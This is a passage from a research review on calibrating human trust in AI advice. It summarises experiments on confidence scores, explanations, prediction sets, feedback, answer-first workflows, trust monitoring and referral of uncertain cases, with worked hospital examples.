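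The participants created the order themselves, so the experiment can't measure how strongly people are drawn to whatever is at the top of a finished list. A physician might read that B and C are nearly tied and still give B the bed because B comes first. Language models used to rank items can also favour certain positions, so Yan and colleagues shuffled the items before showing them to the model. A hospital can't shuffle its whole list without losing the ranking, but it could show B and C side by side, or randomly vary which of them appears first. If physicians still chose whoever came first, the hospital would know that position was affecting their decisions.

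## Whether confidence displays and explanations calibrate reliance

A note that B and C are nearly tied helps only if the physician acts on it, for instance by examining both again. Few experiments have tested how people respond to such a note on a ranked list, though many more have tested single recommendations that come with a confidence score or an explanation.

### Confidence scores and explanations compared

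Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to use eight facts from US census records, such as age and occupation, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and the AI's. Some also saw how often the AI was right about similar people, such as 8 times out of 10.

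People who saw the AI's confidence scores followed it more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to follow it slightly less when its confidence was below 60%. People who didn't see the scores followed it about equally often at every level. The pattern was the same for participants who had to decide whether to hand the case over to the AI without seeing its prediction. Confidence scores therefore helped people calibrate their reliance case by case.

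But the confidence scores did not make the final decisions significantly more accurate. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75% of the time, and the AI was more accurate than the participants at every level of confidence. A low score is a reason to prefer your own judgment only if your judgment is better. If a model is right in 55% of the cases where it is 55% confident, and a physician is right in 50% of the same cases, the physician will make more mistakes by overruling it. High scores encouraged people to accept good advice, but they had usually reached the same answer already.

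Zhang and colleagues then tested explanations on nine more people. A bar chart based on Shapley values showed how much each fact raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers hoped that an uncertain prediction would produce a chart with no strong bars, which would make people more cautious. But these participants followed the AI about equally often whatever its confidence, as did those who saw neither scores nor explanations. With only nine people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit from explanations.

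### Explanations that make wrong advice more persuasive

Several earlier experiments found that people became more accurate when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021) pointed out that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI 75%. Anything that made those participants follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even if they could not tell its good advice from its bad advice.

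Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 42 of 50 reviews in each set and on 13 of 20 test questions. Every group with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews or gave a short written argument for the test questions.

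On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the system also explained its answer. The AI alone was right 84% of the time, so people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations didn't add to that gain. The overall result was the same on the other two tasks.

On beer reviews and test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The averages hid this difference. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by one percentage point on the 42 reviews the AI gets right and lowers it by five points on the eight it gets wrong. Average accuracy barely changes. But if accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanation does considerably more harm than good.

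Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone had correctly judged the reviews it got wrong, so its mistakes may have been obvious enough for participants to learn to discount its advice.

Bansal and colleagues also tried to make explanations less persuasive when the AI was unsure. If the AI's confidence was below a set level, the system highlighted evidence for both answers. People then agreed less often with uncertain recommendations, but their final decisions were no more accurate. As in the income experiment, having a good reason to doubt the AI did not help people find the right answer.

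Participants still liked the better explanations, which experts had written or selected and which presented both sides only when the system was unsure. In the beer task, 70% of participants who saw these explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. For the test questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. A developer who relied on user satisfaction would judge these explanations a success.

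### When an explanation makes checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offered a different account of these disappointing results. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of a correct answer. In a simple version of this idea, checking is worthwhile when

effort of checking < chance the AI is wrong × value of catching the error

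If the AI is wrong one time in five and catching an error is worth ten minutes of work, a reliable check is worth up to two minutes. An explanation that takes five minutes to assess won't change what a sensible person does. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments used explanations that took too much effort to assess. For example, assessing a written argument for an answer to a reading question takes about as much effort as answering the question.

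The study tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits a path led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it recommended, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the first of five studies, 340 people worked on small, medium or large mazes. Without the highlighted route, they accepted more wrong recommendations on medium mazes than on small ones. The route made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help on medium ones. It reduced overreliance on large mazes, where solving the maze alone took much more effort than checking the route for walls.

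In later studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. For example, a highlighted route is easier to check than a written list of directions. In a study of 114 people, a larger payment for correct answers also reduced overreliance. This suggests that participants in low-paid experiments may follow an AI partly because checking isn't worth their time.

The maze results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but under unusually favourable conditions, because each wrong recommendation came with visible proof that it was wrong. The chart of contributions to patient B's score offers no such proof, since it would look the same if the scan belonged to someone else. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the explanations did show what was wrong with the biased models, but noticing that a model had relied on bone density, and realising why this mattered,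 was probably harder than spotting a line through a wall.

### Uncertainty about an answer, a step or a word

A language model's answer can contain several claims, some much less certain than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether people use such answers better if they can see which parts are uncertain. They gave 192 US graduates without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

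The researchers divided participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a single uncertainty number for the whole answer, which the model had estimated itself. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a number for each. The fourth saw words shaded red according to how unlikely the model had been to choose them.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final decisions correct |
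|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading the words increased overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the increase was about the same for right and wrong answers. The other two displays did not significantly change agreement, and none of the three significantly changed accuracy.

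The word-level result depends partly on the experiment's design. When the AI gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a general increase in agreement does as much harm as good. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and the display had the same effects, accuracy would have risen by about 3.6 percentage points, even though people would have been no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

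One problem may be that the probability of a word is a poor guide to the truth of a claim. A model may divide a high probability for one fact among several synonyms, so that each word gets a low probability, or it may give a high probability to a common mistake. A reader could then trust a false statement because none of it is marked in red.

Participants who saw the diagram of reasoning steps checked less before deciding. They clicked on links at an estimated rate of 0.32 per question, compared with 0.56 for those who saw no uncertainty, and also searched the web less. They may have relied too much on the system's account of its own reliability. But they searched about twice as often when the answer was wrong as when it was right, whereas people who saw no uncertainty did not search significantly more when it was wrong. The diagram may therefore have helped people direct their checking better,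 though it did not lead to more correct decisions.

The diagram and the single figure for the whole answer also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, by 0.29 and 0.16 points respectively on a five-point scale. Neither display changed their confidence in the AI, so a display meant to make people doubt the system may instead reduce their confidence in themselves.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of detail, because the displays looked different and the word-level figures came from a different calculation. Villavicencio and colleagues chose them to resemble current practice, and deliberately did not select answers with accurate uncertainty figures. A better estimate of uncertainty might have helped more in any of the three formats.

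### Uncertain forecasts for hospital staff

Professionals can also misread uncertainty displays about their own work. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a scheduling tool on 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. The tool forecast how much care patients would need over the next 30 days and how many staff would be absent. A shaded band around each forecast showed the range of likely values, and a wider band meant more uncertainty.

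The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1, counting off for both the days staff missed and the days they named wrongly. Staff averaged at least 0.94 when asked which days required changes to the schedule. When asked on which days the forecast of care needs was least uncertain, they averaged only 0.38, even though the tool had an information button that explained the bands. With a version that also showed how last month's forecasts had turned out, staff did no better on that question, scoring 0.28.

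Staff rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.00 out of 7 without the bands and 3.94 with them. Lower confidence might be appropriate if the forecasts really were uncertain. But many participants could not tell which forecasts were more uncertain, so they had little basis for being more cautious on some days than on others.

The tool also recommended changes to the schedule, with or without a brief reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". Staff accepted an average of 4.50 out of six recommendations when given reasons and 4.44 when not. Eye tracking showed that the reasons drew attention to the recommendations and away from the schedule, whose median share of viewing time fell from 71% to 64%. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people with written explanations similarly opened fewer documents. In both cases, reading the explanation seems to have taken some of the time people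 would otherwise have spent looking at the evidence.

With only 16 participants, the scheduling study could easily have missed a modest effect on acceptance. It also measured how many recommendations staff accepted, not whether they accepted the good ones and rejected the bad ones. The study therefore provides good evidence that the bands were hard to read, but little evidence about whether either feature calibrated reliance.

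### Prediction sets as advice

A prediction set lists more possible answers when the model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that tested whether people can use this information. Participants identified objects in difficult photographs, emotions in Reddit comments, or the type of thing named in a Wikipedia sentence. One group had no help, another always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a prediction set.

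The researchers matched the two kinds of advice to contain the right answer about equally often. For the photographs, the fixed lists of three answers contained it 95.0% of the time and the prediction sets 94.1%, but the prediction sets averaged only 1.68 answers. In all three tasks, people who saw prediction sets were significantly more accurate than people who saw the fixed lists.

Cresswell and colleagues concluded that people use the uncertainty conveyed by the size of a set. A simpler possible explanation is that a set with one or two answers leaves fewer wrong ones to choose from, which could help even someone who never thinks about what its size means. The trial also had no group that saw one recommended answer with a confidence score, so it can't show whether sets or scores express uncertainty better.

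In a 2025 paper on conformal prediction and human decisions, Jessica Hullman and colleagues questioned how useful prediction sets are as advice, arguing that it is unclear how a guarantee about average coverage relates to a decision maker's goals. In the hospital example, the prediction sets with 90% coverage contained only "stable" for patients D and E. But both patients' estimated risks are well above 0.09, the threshold for giving a free bed when a missed deterioration is ten times as harmful as a needless bed. A physician who read "stable" as a reason to leave them on the ward would make the wrong decision, even though the sets met their guarantee.

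The 90% guarantee is an average, so a physician who knows something unusual about a patient also can't tell from it how likely the set is to be right for that patient. A calibrated probability at least gives the physician a number to adjust and compare with a threshold.

### Why a calibrated model may not be enough

Even a calibrated probability can be hard to combine with a person's own judgment. Suppose a physician estimates each patient's risk before seeing an AI's score, and we group 400 patients by the two estimates. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of the 100 patients in each group later deteriorate.

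| Physician's own estimate | AI score 0.20 | AI score 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2 | 75 |
| Higher | 38 | 45 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 200 patients with a score of 0.20 deteriorate, and so do 120 of the 200 with a score of 0.60. The physician's estimates are also informative, because patients with higher estimates deteriorate slightly more often overall. But among patients with an AI score of 0.60, those with higher physician estimates are at lower risk. This might happen if many of them have a long-standing lung condition that looks alarming both on the scan and at the bedside but is stable.

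If both kinds of error are equally harmful, a patient should get a bed when the risk is at least 50%. The best rule is therefore to give beds only to patients with an AI score of 0.60 and a lower estimate from the physician, which results in 290 correct decisions out of 400. Few physicians would discover this rule, because it means refusing beds to patients for whom both the AI score and the physician's estimate are higher. The best rule that avoids this is to give a bed to everyone with an AI score of 0.60, which results in 280 correct decisions.

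Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that in infinitely many decision problems, a person who sensibly becomes more willing to act as their own confidence or the AI's rises can't make the best decisions, even with a perfectly calibrated model. They propose aligning the AI's confidence with the person's. In a perfectly aligned system, the true probability never falls when one or both confidence estimates rise and neither falls. They proved that such a person can then make optimal decisions, and that a small departure from alignment makes those decisions only slightly worse.

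One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, the AI would show 0.02 or 0.75 when the physician's estimate was lower, and 0.38 or 0.45 when it was higher. The physician could then give a bed to everyone above 0.50 and make all 290 correct decisions. This requires the physician to record an estimate before seeing the AI's score.

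*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the theory on 703 people using a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI's estimate and could change their guess. The researchers controlled which cards people saw so that the AI's confidence aligned more closely with participants' own confidence in some groups than in others. Each group had about 100 people, and another 302 supplied data for recalibrating the AI.

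Alignment seemed to matter most for people who started with the worse guess. They switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the well-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned group. But the groups saw different cards, some more misleading than others. The researchers allowed for this by comparing people who started with the better guess separately from those who started with the worse one, but the groups could still have differed in other ways.

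A cleaner comparison used the same cards but recalibrated the AI for the poorly aligned group. This cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and, as the theory predicted, raised the rate of good final guesses, but only by about two percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong when people had started with the better guess and weak otherwise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that more calibration data might increase the gain.

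Alignment could also make it easier to learn when to rely on an AI. In the card game, the researchers divided people's confidence into four levels, and the AI's confidence had 13. Without alignment, someone might have to learn the best response to each of the 52 combinations. With alignment, they need only learn four thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, analysed this difference mathematically using regret, the total value a learner loses by not knowing the best rule from the start. If H is the number of levels of human confidence, B the number of levels of AI confidence and T the number of decisions, then

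without alignment, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T)

with perfect alignment, regret can grow no faster than √(H × T × log T)

The number of AI confidence levels no longer matters in the second case. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and four earlier tasks. Algorithms built on the assumption that a higher AI score always means a higher probability learned faster than one built without it, except on one task where the assumption was clearly false.

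No new people took part, so the results don't show that a physician would learn faster. The analysis also assumes that the learner finds out the correct answer after every decision, which is realistic for cards but not for decisions such as hiring.

### Following too little or following the wrong advice

Someone who uses an AI poorly may follow it too often or too rarely, or about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Final accuracy does not show which of these happened. The framework of Guo and colleagues separates the losses from these errors by comparing the person with an ideal decision maker who has the same information.

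Dr Moss and Dr Reyes, the two physicians from the earlier example, each disagreed with the AI about 40 of 100 patients. The AI was right about 30 of the 40 and the physician about the other 10. Suppose both physicians could have seen that 28 of the 40 patients were typical and 12 were unusual. The AI was right about 26 of the typical patients but only 4 of the unusual ones.

An ideal physician would follow the AI for typical patients and keep their own judgment for unusual ones, making 34 correct decisions in the 40 disagreements. Adding the 50 cases where the physician and the AI both started out right gives a total of 84. The ideal physician would switch to the AI's advice 28 times, but Dr Moss and Dr Reyes each switched 21 times. A physician who switched 21 times, and only for typical patients, could expect 78 correct decisions in total.

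| Decision maker | Times followed AI in 40 disagreements | Correct decisions | Lost by following at the wrong rate | Lost by choosing the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal physician | 28 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Dr Moss | 21 | 75 | 6 | 3 |
| Dr Reyes | 21 | 61 | 6 | 17 |
| Someone who always follows | 40 | 80 | 4 | 0 |

Both physicians followed the AI too rarely when they disagreed with it, and each missed six correct decisions as a result. Dr Moss missed another three by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it, and Dr Reyes missed another 17. The AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, but the ideal physician would follow 88 of its recommendations, including the 60 cases of initial agreement. Each physician followed 81, which had looked like almost perfect calibration because it is close to the AI's 80 correct recommendations.

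The last row shows why both losses are needed. Someone who always follows the AI loses no correct decisions by choosing the wrong cases to follow it on, because they follow it on every case, but they lose four by following it too often.

This distinction helps explain why explanations looked effective in some experiments and not in others. An explanation that makes people accept more advice, whether correct or incorrect, will help if they had followed the AI too rarely, as probably happened with the fake hotel reviews, but will hurt if they already follow it too often. The highlighted routes in the large mazes probably reduced the other loss by letting people see which recommendations were wrong.

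The framework requires researchers to know what information people had. If Dr Moss noticed something at the bedside that they did not record, the ideal total should be higher than 84. Benk and Sokol's objection about unsettled goals still applies.

### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026, using AI agents to find the experiments, read them and extract the results.

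To compare different tasks, both analyses use Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average performance of people with AI − average performance of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The comparison is people alone for augmentation, and the better of people or the AI alone for synergy.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 |
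| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results used for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Experiments with explanations | No significant difference | Greater augmentation |

Both analyses found that people did better with AI than without it, but worse on average than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. For the first comparison, called augmentation, the 2026 estimate uses 1,955 results from 420 papers. The estimate for the second, called synergy, uses far fewer because most experiments did not test the AI by itself. Without eight unusual experiments, the synergy estimate was smaller but still negative, at −0.20.

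The averages combine cases with opposite results. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI pairs did better than either partner alone when people were better than the AI (a synergy of 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One experiment in that analysis used the same design for several tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

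Neither analysis directly measures trust calibration. A physician who copied every recommendation would show more augmentation than Dr Moss, despite not distinguishing good advice from bad. Negative synergy is equally ambiguous, because a human-AI pair can perform worse than the AI alone by rejecting too much good advice or by failing to catch the AI's mistakes. Separating these possibilities would require the kind of case-by-case data researchers use to calculate RAIR and RSR.

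The results for explanations need similar caution. In 2024, neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly affected augmentation or synergy, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might give them less attention. In 2026, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed greater augmentation. Explanations from generative AI may be more useful than the older kinds, but nobody randomly assigned explanations across the 420 papers, so the experiments that included them may have differed in other ways.

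Studies that included explanations may, for example, have used stronger models. The 2026 analysis also found greater augmentation when the AI was better than people at the task, so explanations could be associated with greater augmentation even if they had no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so they treat such results as ideas for new experiments. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, randomly assigned explanations to people who did the same task with the same AI, and found no significant gain.

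The 2026 analysis also found greater augmentation and synergy when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. The same caution applies, since researchers might divide a task only when it has parts that clearly suit either people or AI.

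## Feedback, training and workflow as ways to calibrate reliance

Confidence scores and explanations change what a system shows about a case. Organisations can also change what people learn about the system's track record, or how people and the system divide the work. The most direct experiments of this kind tested feedback, which tells people after each decision whether the system's advice was right.

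### Feedback on whether the advice was right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people took advice from the same assistant several times. Among people who got feedback, 67% followed an assistant that had always been right, and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

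These figures come from the third experiment, which had 420 students. Each answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Some then saw a one-line hint giving GPT-4.5's answer, while others discussed five of the questions with it for up to five minutes each and answered again. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. The fifth conversation was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

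| Assistant's record | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Everyone who followed the assistant in the fifth round gave up a right answer, so all eight percentages measure overreliance. In the conversations, feedback made students less likely to follow the assistant with the bad record, but more likely to follow the one with the good record the only time it was wrong. Following an adviser with a perfect record is reasonable, but students could not tell from the record that this advice was an exception.

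Feedback also worked less well when people were unsure of their own answers. In the first experiment, 123 students got feedback and ended with a question they had little confidence about. Students whose assistant had made four confirmed errors in a row rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still followed it on that question. In the second experiment, 128 students did the same task without feedback and followed the assistant about 90% of the time, whether it had been right always, half the time or never.

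Students without feedback noticed some of the false claims. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But rejecting some of its claims didn't make them more wary of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need outside confirmation before they conclude that an adviser is unreliable.

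The fourth experiment recruited US adults online, gave them all feedback, and compared GPT-5 with human advisers. In the last round, people followed the AI 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. People followed the AI in 83% of first-round disagreements, before it had a track record, so the main effect of feedback was to lower trust that had started high.

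The experiments took place in single sessions, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. The models were instructed to argue for an assigned answer, and a model that makes a mistake without such an instruction might argue less persuasively. The feedback was also immediate and certain, whereas Jones and colleagues point out that real outcomes often arrive late, have several possible causes, or never become known.

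### Telling people where a model fails

An organisation that can't give feedback on every decision could describe the model's weaknesses before people start using it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 UK adults, who rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, and three others saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain predictions or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

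Examples alone made little difference. Ventura and colleagues then compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. The group that learned about the distorted photographs differed in calibration from the group with no examples on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. The two groups did not differ on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers allowed for people's earlier attitudes to AI.

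Which 15 cases people saw explained far more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did. This is partly because the AI was more accurate on some sets of cases than on others, so someone who gave every prediction the same rating would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another.

The study found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This agrees with the experiments by Jones and colleagues, since participants never learned the correct diagnoses, but the researchers could not fit a reliable statistical model of calibration over time. Participants rated the predictions but made no diagnoses of their own, so the study can't show whether knowing the limitations would change reliance.

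In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) gave people information about the AI's weaknesses alongside each case. They trained a decision tree to predict which of the AI's answers would be wrong. The tree sorted cases into groups, and the system displayed the AI's accuracy for that case's group, such as 82.5%. The 272 participants judged whether 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, with feedback after every answer. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

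| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Prediction and AI's confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The group that saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases made one more correct decision in every 40 than the group that saw only its predictions. People who saw an ordinary confidence score did about as well, so the second model had no clear advantage.

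The researchers chose cases so that the figure shown to participants, either confidence or accuracy on similar cases, was low for half of the AI's errors and misleadingly high for the other half. People who saw this figure followed the AI less when the figure was low and more when it was high than people who saw only the prediction. A warning about weaknesses can therefore increase overreliance on the errors it misses. This warning missed many because the decision tree correctly classified only 66% of predictions as right or wrong.

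### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing the workflow so that people must think before accepting advice. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions, in which people waited for the AI's suggestion, chose whether to see it, or gave their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked them less. A 2022 study of veterinary radiologists found that those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often.

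A more recent experiment, reported in *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of them. Of the 298 people who finished, 146 gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Nobody got feedback until the end.

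People who answered first had about 58% higher odds of accepting a wrong recommendation, and adding explanations did not significantly change this. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's recommendation. Everyone saw the same four wrong recommendations, so the result might have been different with other errors.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at how 283 people doing the same task used advice after answering first. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it. But they spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases, and took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

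The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong answer. Only 13% of people followed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Answering first may therefore encourage people to examine the AI's reasoning only when it disagrees with them. If so, it would do little about errors that the person and the AI share, such as those Dr Moss and the AI both made about the same ten patients.

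People who took less than two seconds over their final answer were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds. The quick decisions were not necessarily careless, and may have been more accurate because easy cases need less thought.

A workflow can also change reliance without clearly changing trust. In the 2026 experiment, answering first had no overall effect on trust ratings. In a study by He and colleagues, having people work through a fact-checking system's steps likewise did not significantly change how much they trusted it.

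If giving a first answer makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, as the 2026 result suggests, the reliance measures RAIR and RSR may overstate overreliance in workplaces where people see the advice immediately. Spillner and colleagues suggest using the two-step workflow mainly for research and showing the advice immediately in practice. One experiment is not enough to settle that question, particularly when earlier studies found the reverse.

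Other ways of making people think may work better. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which combining explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes.

### Estimating who is more likely to be right

Instead of making people think harder about every case, a system could encourage independent thought only where the person is likelier than the AI to be right. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated this in four steps:

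1. Ask the person to judge a small number of cases.
2. Use their answers to infer the rules they seem to follow.
3. Let them correct those rules.
4. Apply the rules to similar past cases with known outcomes, and calculate how often the person would have been right, giving more weight to the most similar cases.

Suppose Dr Moss's rules would have given the right answer for 6 of 10 equally similar past patients. If the AI is 70% confident about the new patient, the system would encourage Dr Moss to follow the AI. If the rules had been right for 8 of the 10, the system would encourage Dr Moss to rely on their own judgment. A fixed threshold for the AI's confidence would treat both situations the same.

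Ma and colleagues tried three ways of using estimates of how likely the person and the AI each were to be right. One showed both estimates to the person. The others used them to decide how to present the AI's advice, taking advantage of people's tendency to stay close to a suggestion when the AI was more likely to be right, and pushing people to think independently when they were more likely to be right themselves.

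In an income-prediction experiment with 293 people, all three versions led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong, and also improved decisions. Unlike the human-aligned confidence discussed earlier, this approach estimates a person's accuracy instead of relying on how confident they feel, which is often a poor guide to accuracy.

The rules can use only information that the system has recorded. If Dr Moss notices that a patient is breathing faster but the system has not recorded this, the estimate for Dr Moss stays the same. The system could then push Dr Moss towards the AI's answer even though Dr Moss has a good reason to reject it.

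### Monitoring trust during use

Instead of relying on training or a fixed workflow, a system could watch for misplaced trust and respond when it appears. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a prototype that calculates

gap = estimated human trust − estimated system trustworthiness

Both estimates run from 0 to 1. The estimate of human trust comes from people's ratings and from whether they accept the system's answers. The estimate of trustworthiness combines evidence about those answers, using a variant of Dempster-Shafer combination that redistributes conflict instead of discarding it. If estimated trust exceeds estimated trustworthiness by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, the system reports overtrust and displays a warning to check the output carefully.

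Fifteen people used the prototype for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 recorded steps. Warnings alone had little effect, with estimated human trust staying the same in 21 of 26 cases of overtrust. Correcting the system's answer narrowed the gap between estimated human trust and the system's trustworthiness score in all six cases of overtrust where observers tried it. But the prototype counts a correction as evidence that the system is trustworthy, so the gap narrowed because the system's score rose, not because people became more cautious. In three of the six cases, their estimated trust rose too.

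The prototype also had trouble detecting misplaced trust. Its estimate of the system's trustworthiness started at 0.925, the language model's score on a general benchmark, while its estimate of people's trust started at an average of 0.658. It therefore classified all 15 people as trusting the system too little before they saw any answers. Ding and colleagues set the strictest threshold for legal tasks, but those tasks triggered the fewest responses because the gaps between estimated trust and trustworthiness were smaller.

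The prototype could not evaluate its own answers. Human observers entered the evidence by hand, inserted errors and chose when to intervene. Ding and colleagues present the study as a demonstration, not a test of whether monitoring improves calibration. A working version would need an independent way to detect wrong answers, which it could then use to correct them.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

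A system can also decide the cases it is confident about and refer the rest to people, as in the court-case study. Referral is worthwhile when

(person's chance of being right − AI's chance of being right) × cost of an error > cost of a review

In an invented example, a system processes 1,000 cases with four levels of calibrated confidence, and each review takes a person six minutes.

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI's errors | Errors if people decide |
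|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 500 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 30 | 24 |
| 0.70 | 150 | 45 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 20 | 15 |

The next table shows what happens as the system refers more cases.

| Cases referred | Number of reviews | Hours of review | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 105 |
| Confidence of 0.60 | 50 | 5 | 100 |
| Confidence of 0.70 or below | 200 | 20 | 85 |
| Confidence of 0.90 or below | 500 | 50 | 79 |
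| All | 1,000 | 100 | 89 |

Reviewing the 200 least certain cases prevents one error for each hour of work. Reviewing the next 300 prevents one error for every five hours, which might be worthwhile in cancer screening but not in sorting customer complaints. Reviewing the last 500 would add errors, because the AI is more accurate than people on those cases.

An organisation can instead set the threshold to limit the system's own error rate, but this may leave most of the work to people, as it did in the court cases. With a ranked list, the system could refer the options in the cut-off zone, such as patients B and C, to people.

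Reviewers who see the AI's answer still need calibrated trust. In the example, the AI is right in 89.5% of all cases but in only 67.5% of the 200 it refers at a threshold of 0.70. People working alone would be right in 77.5% of those 200. Reviewers who trust the AI because of its overall record might copy its answers, and 20 hours of review would then leave all 105 of its errors uncorrected. Hiding the AI's answer would prevent copying, but reviewers would lose 135 correct suggestions.

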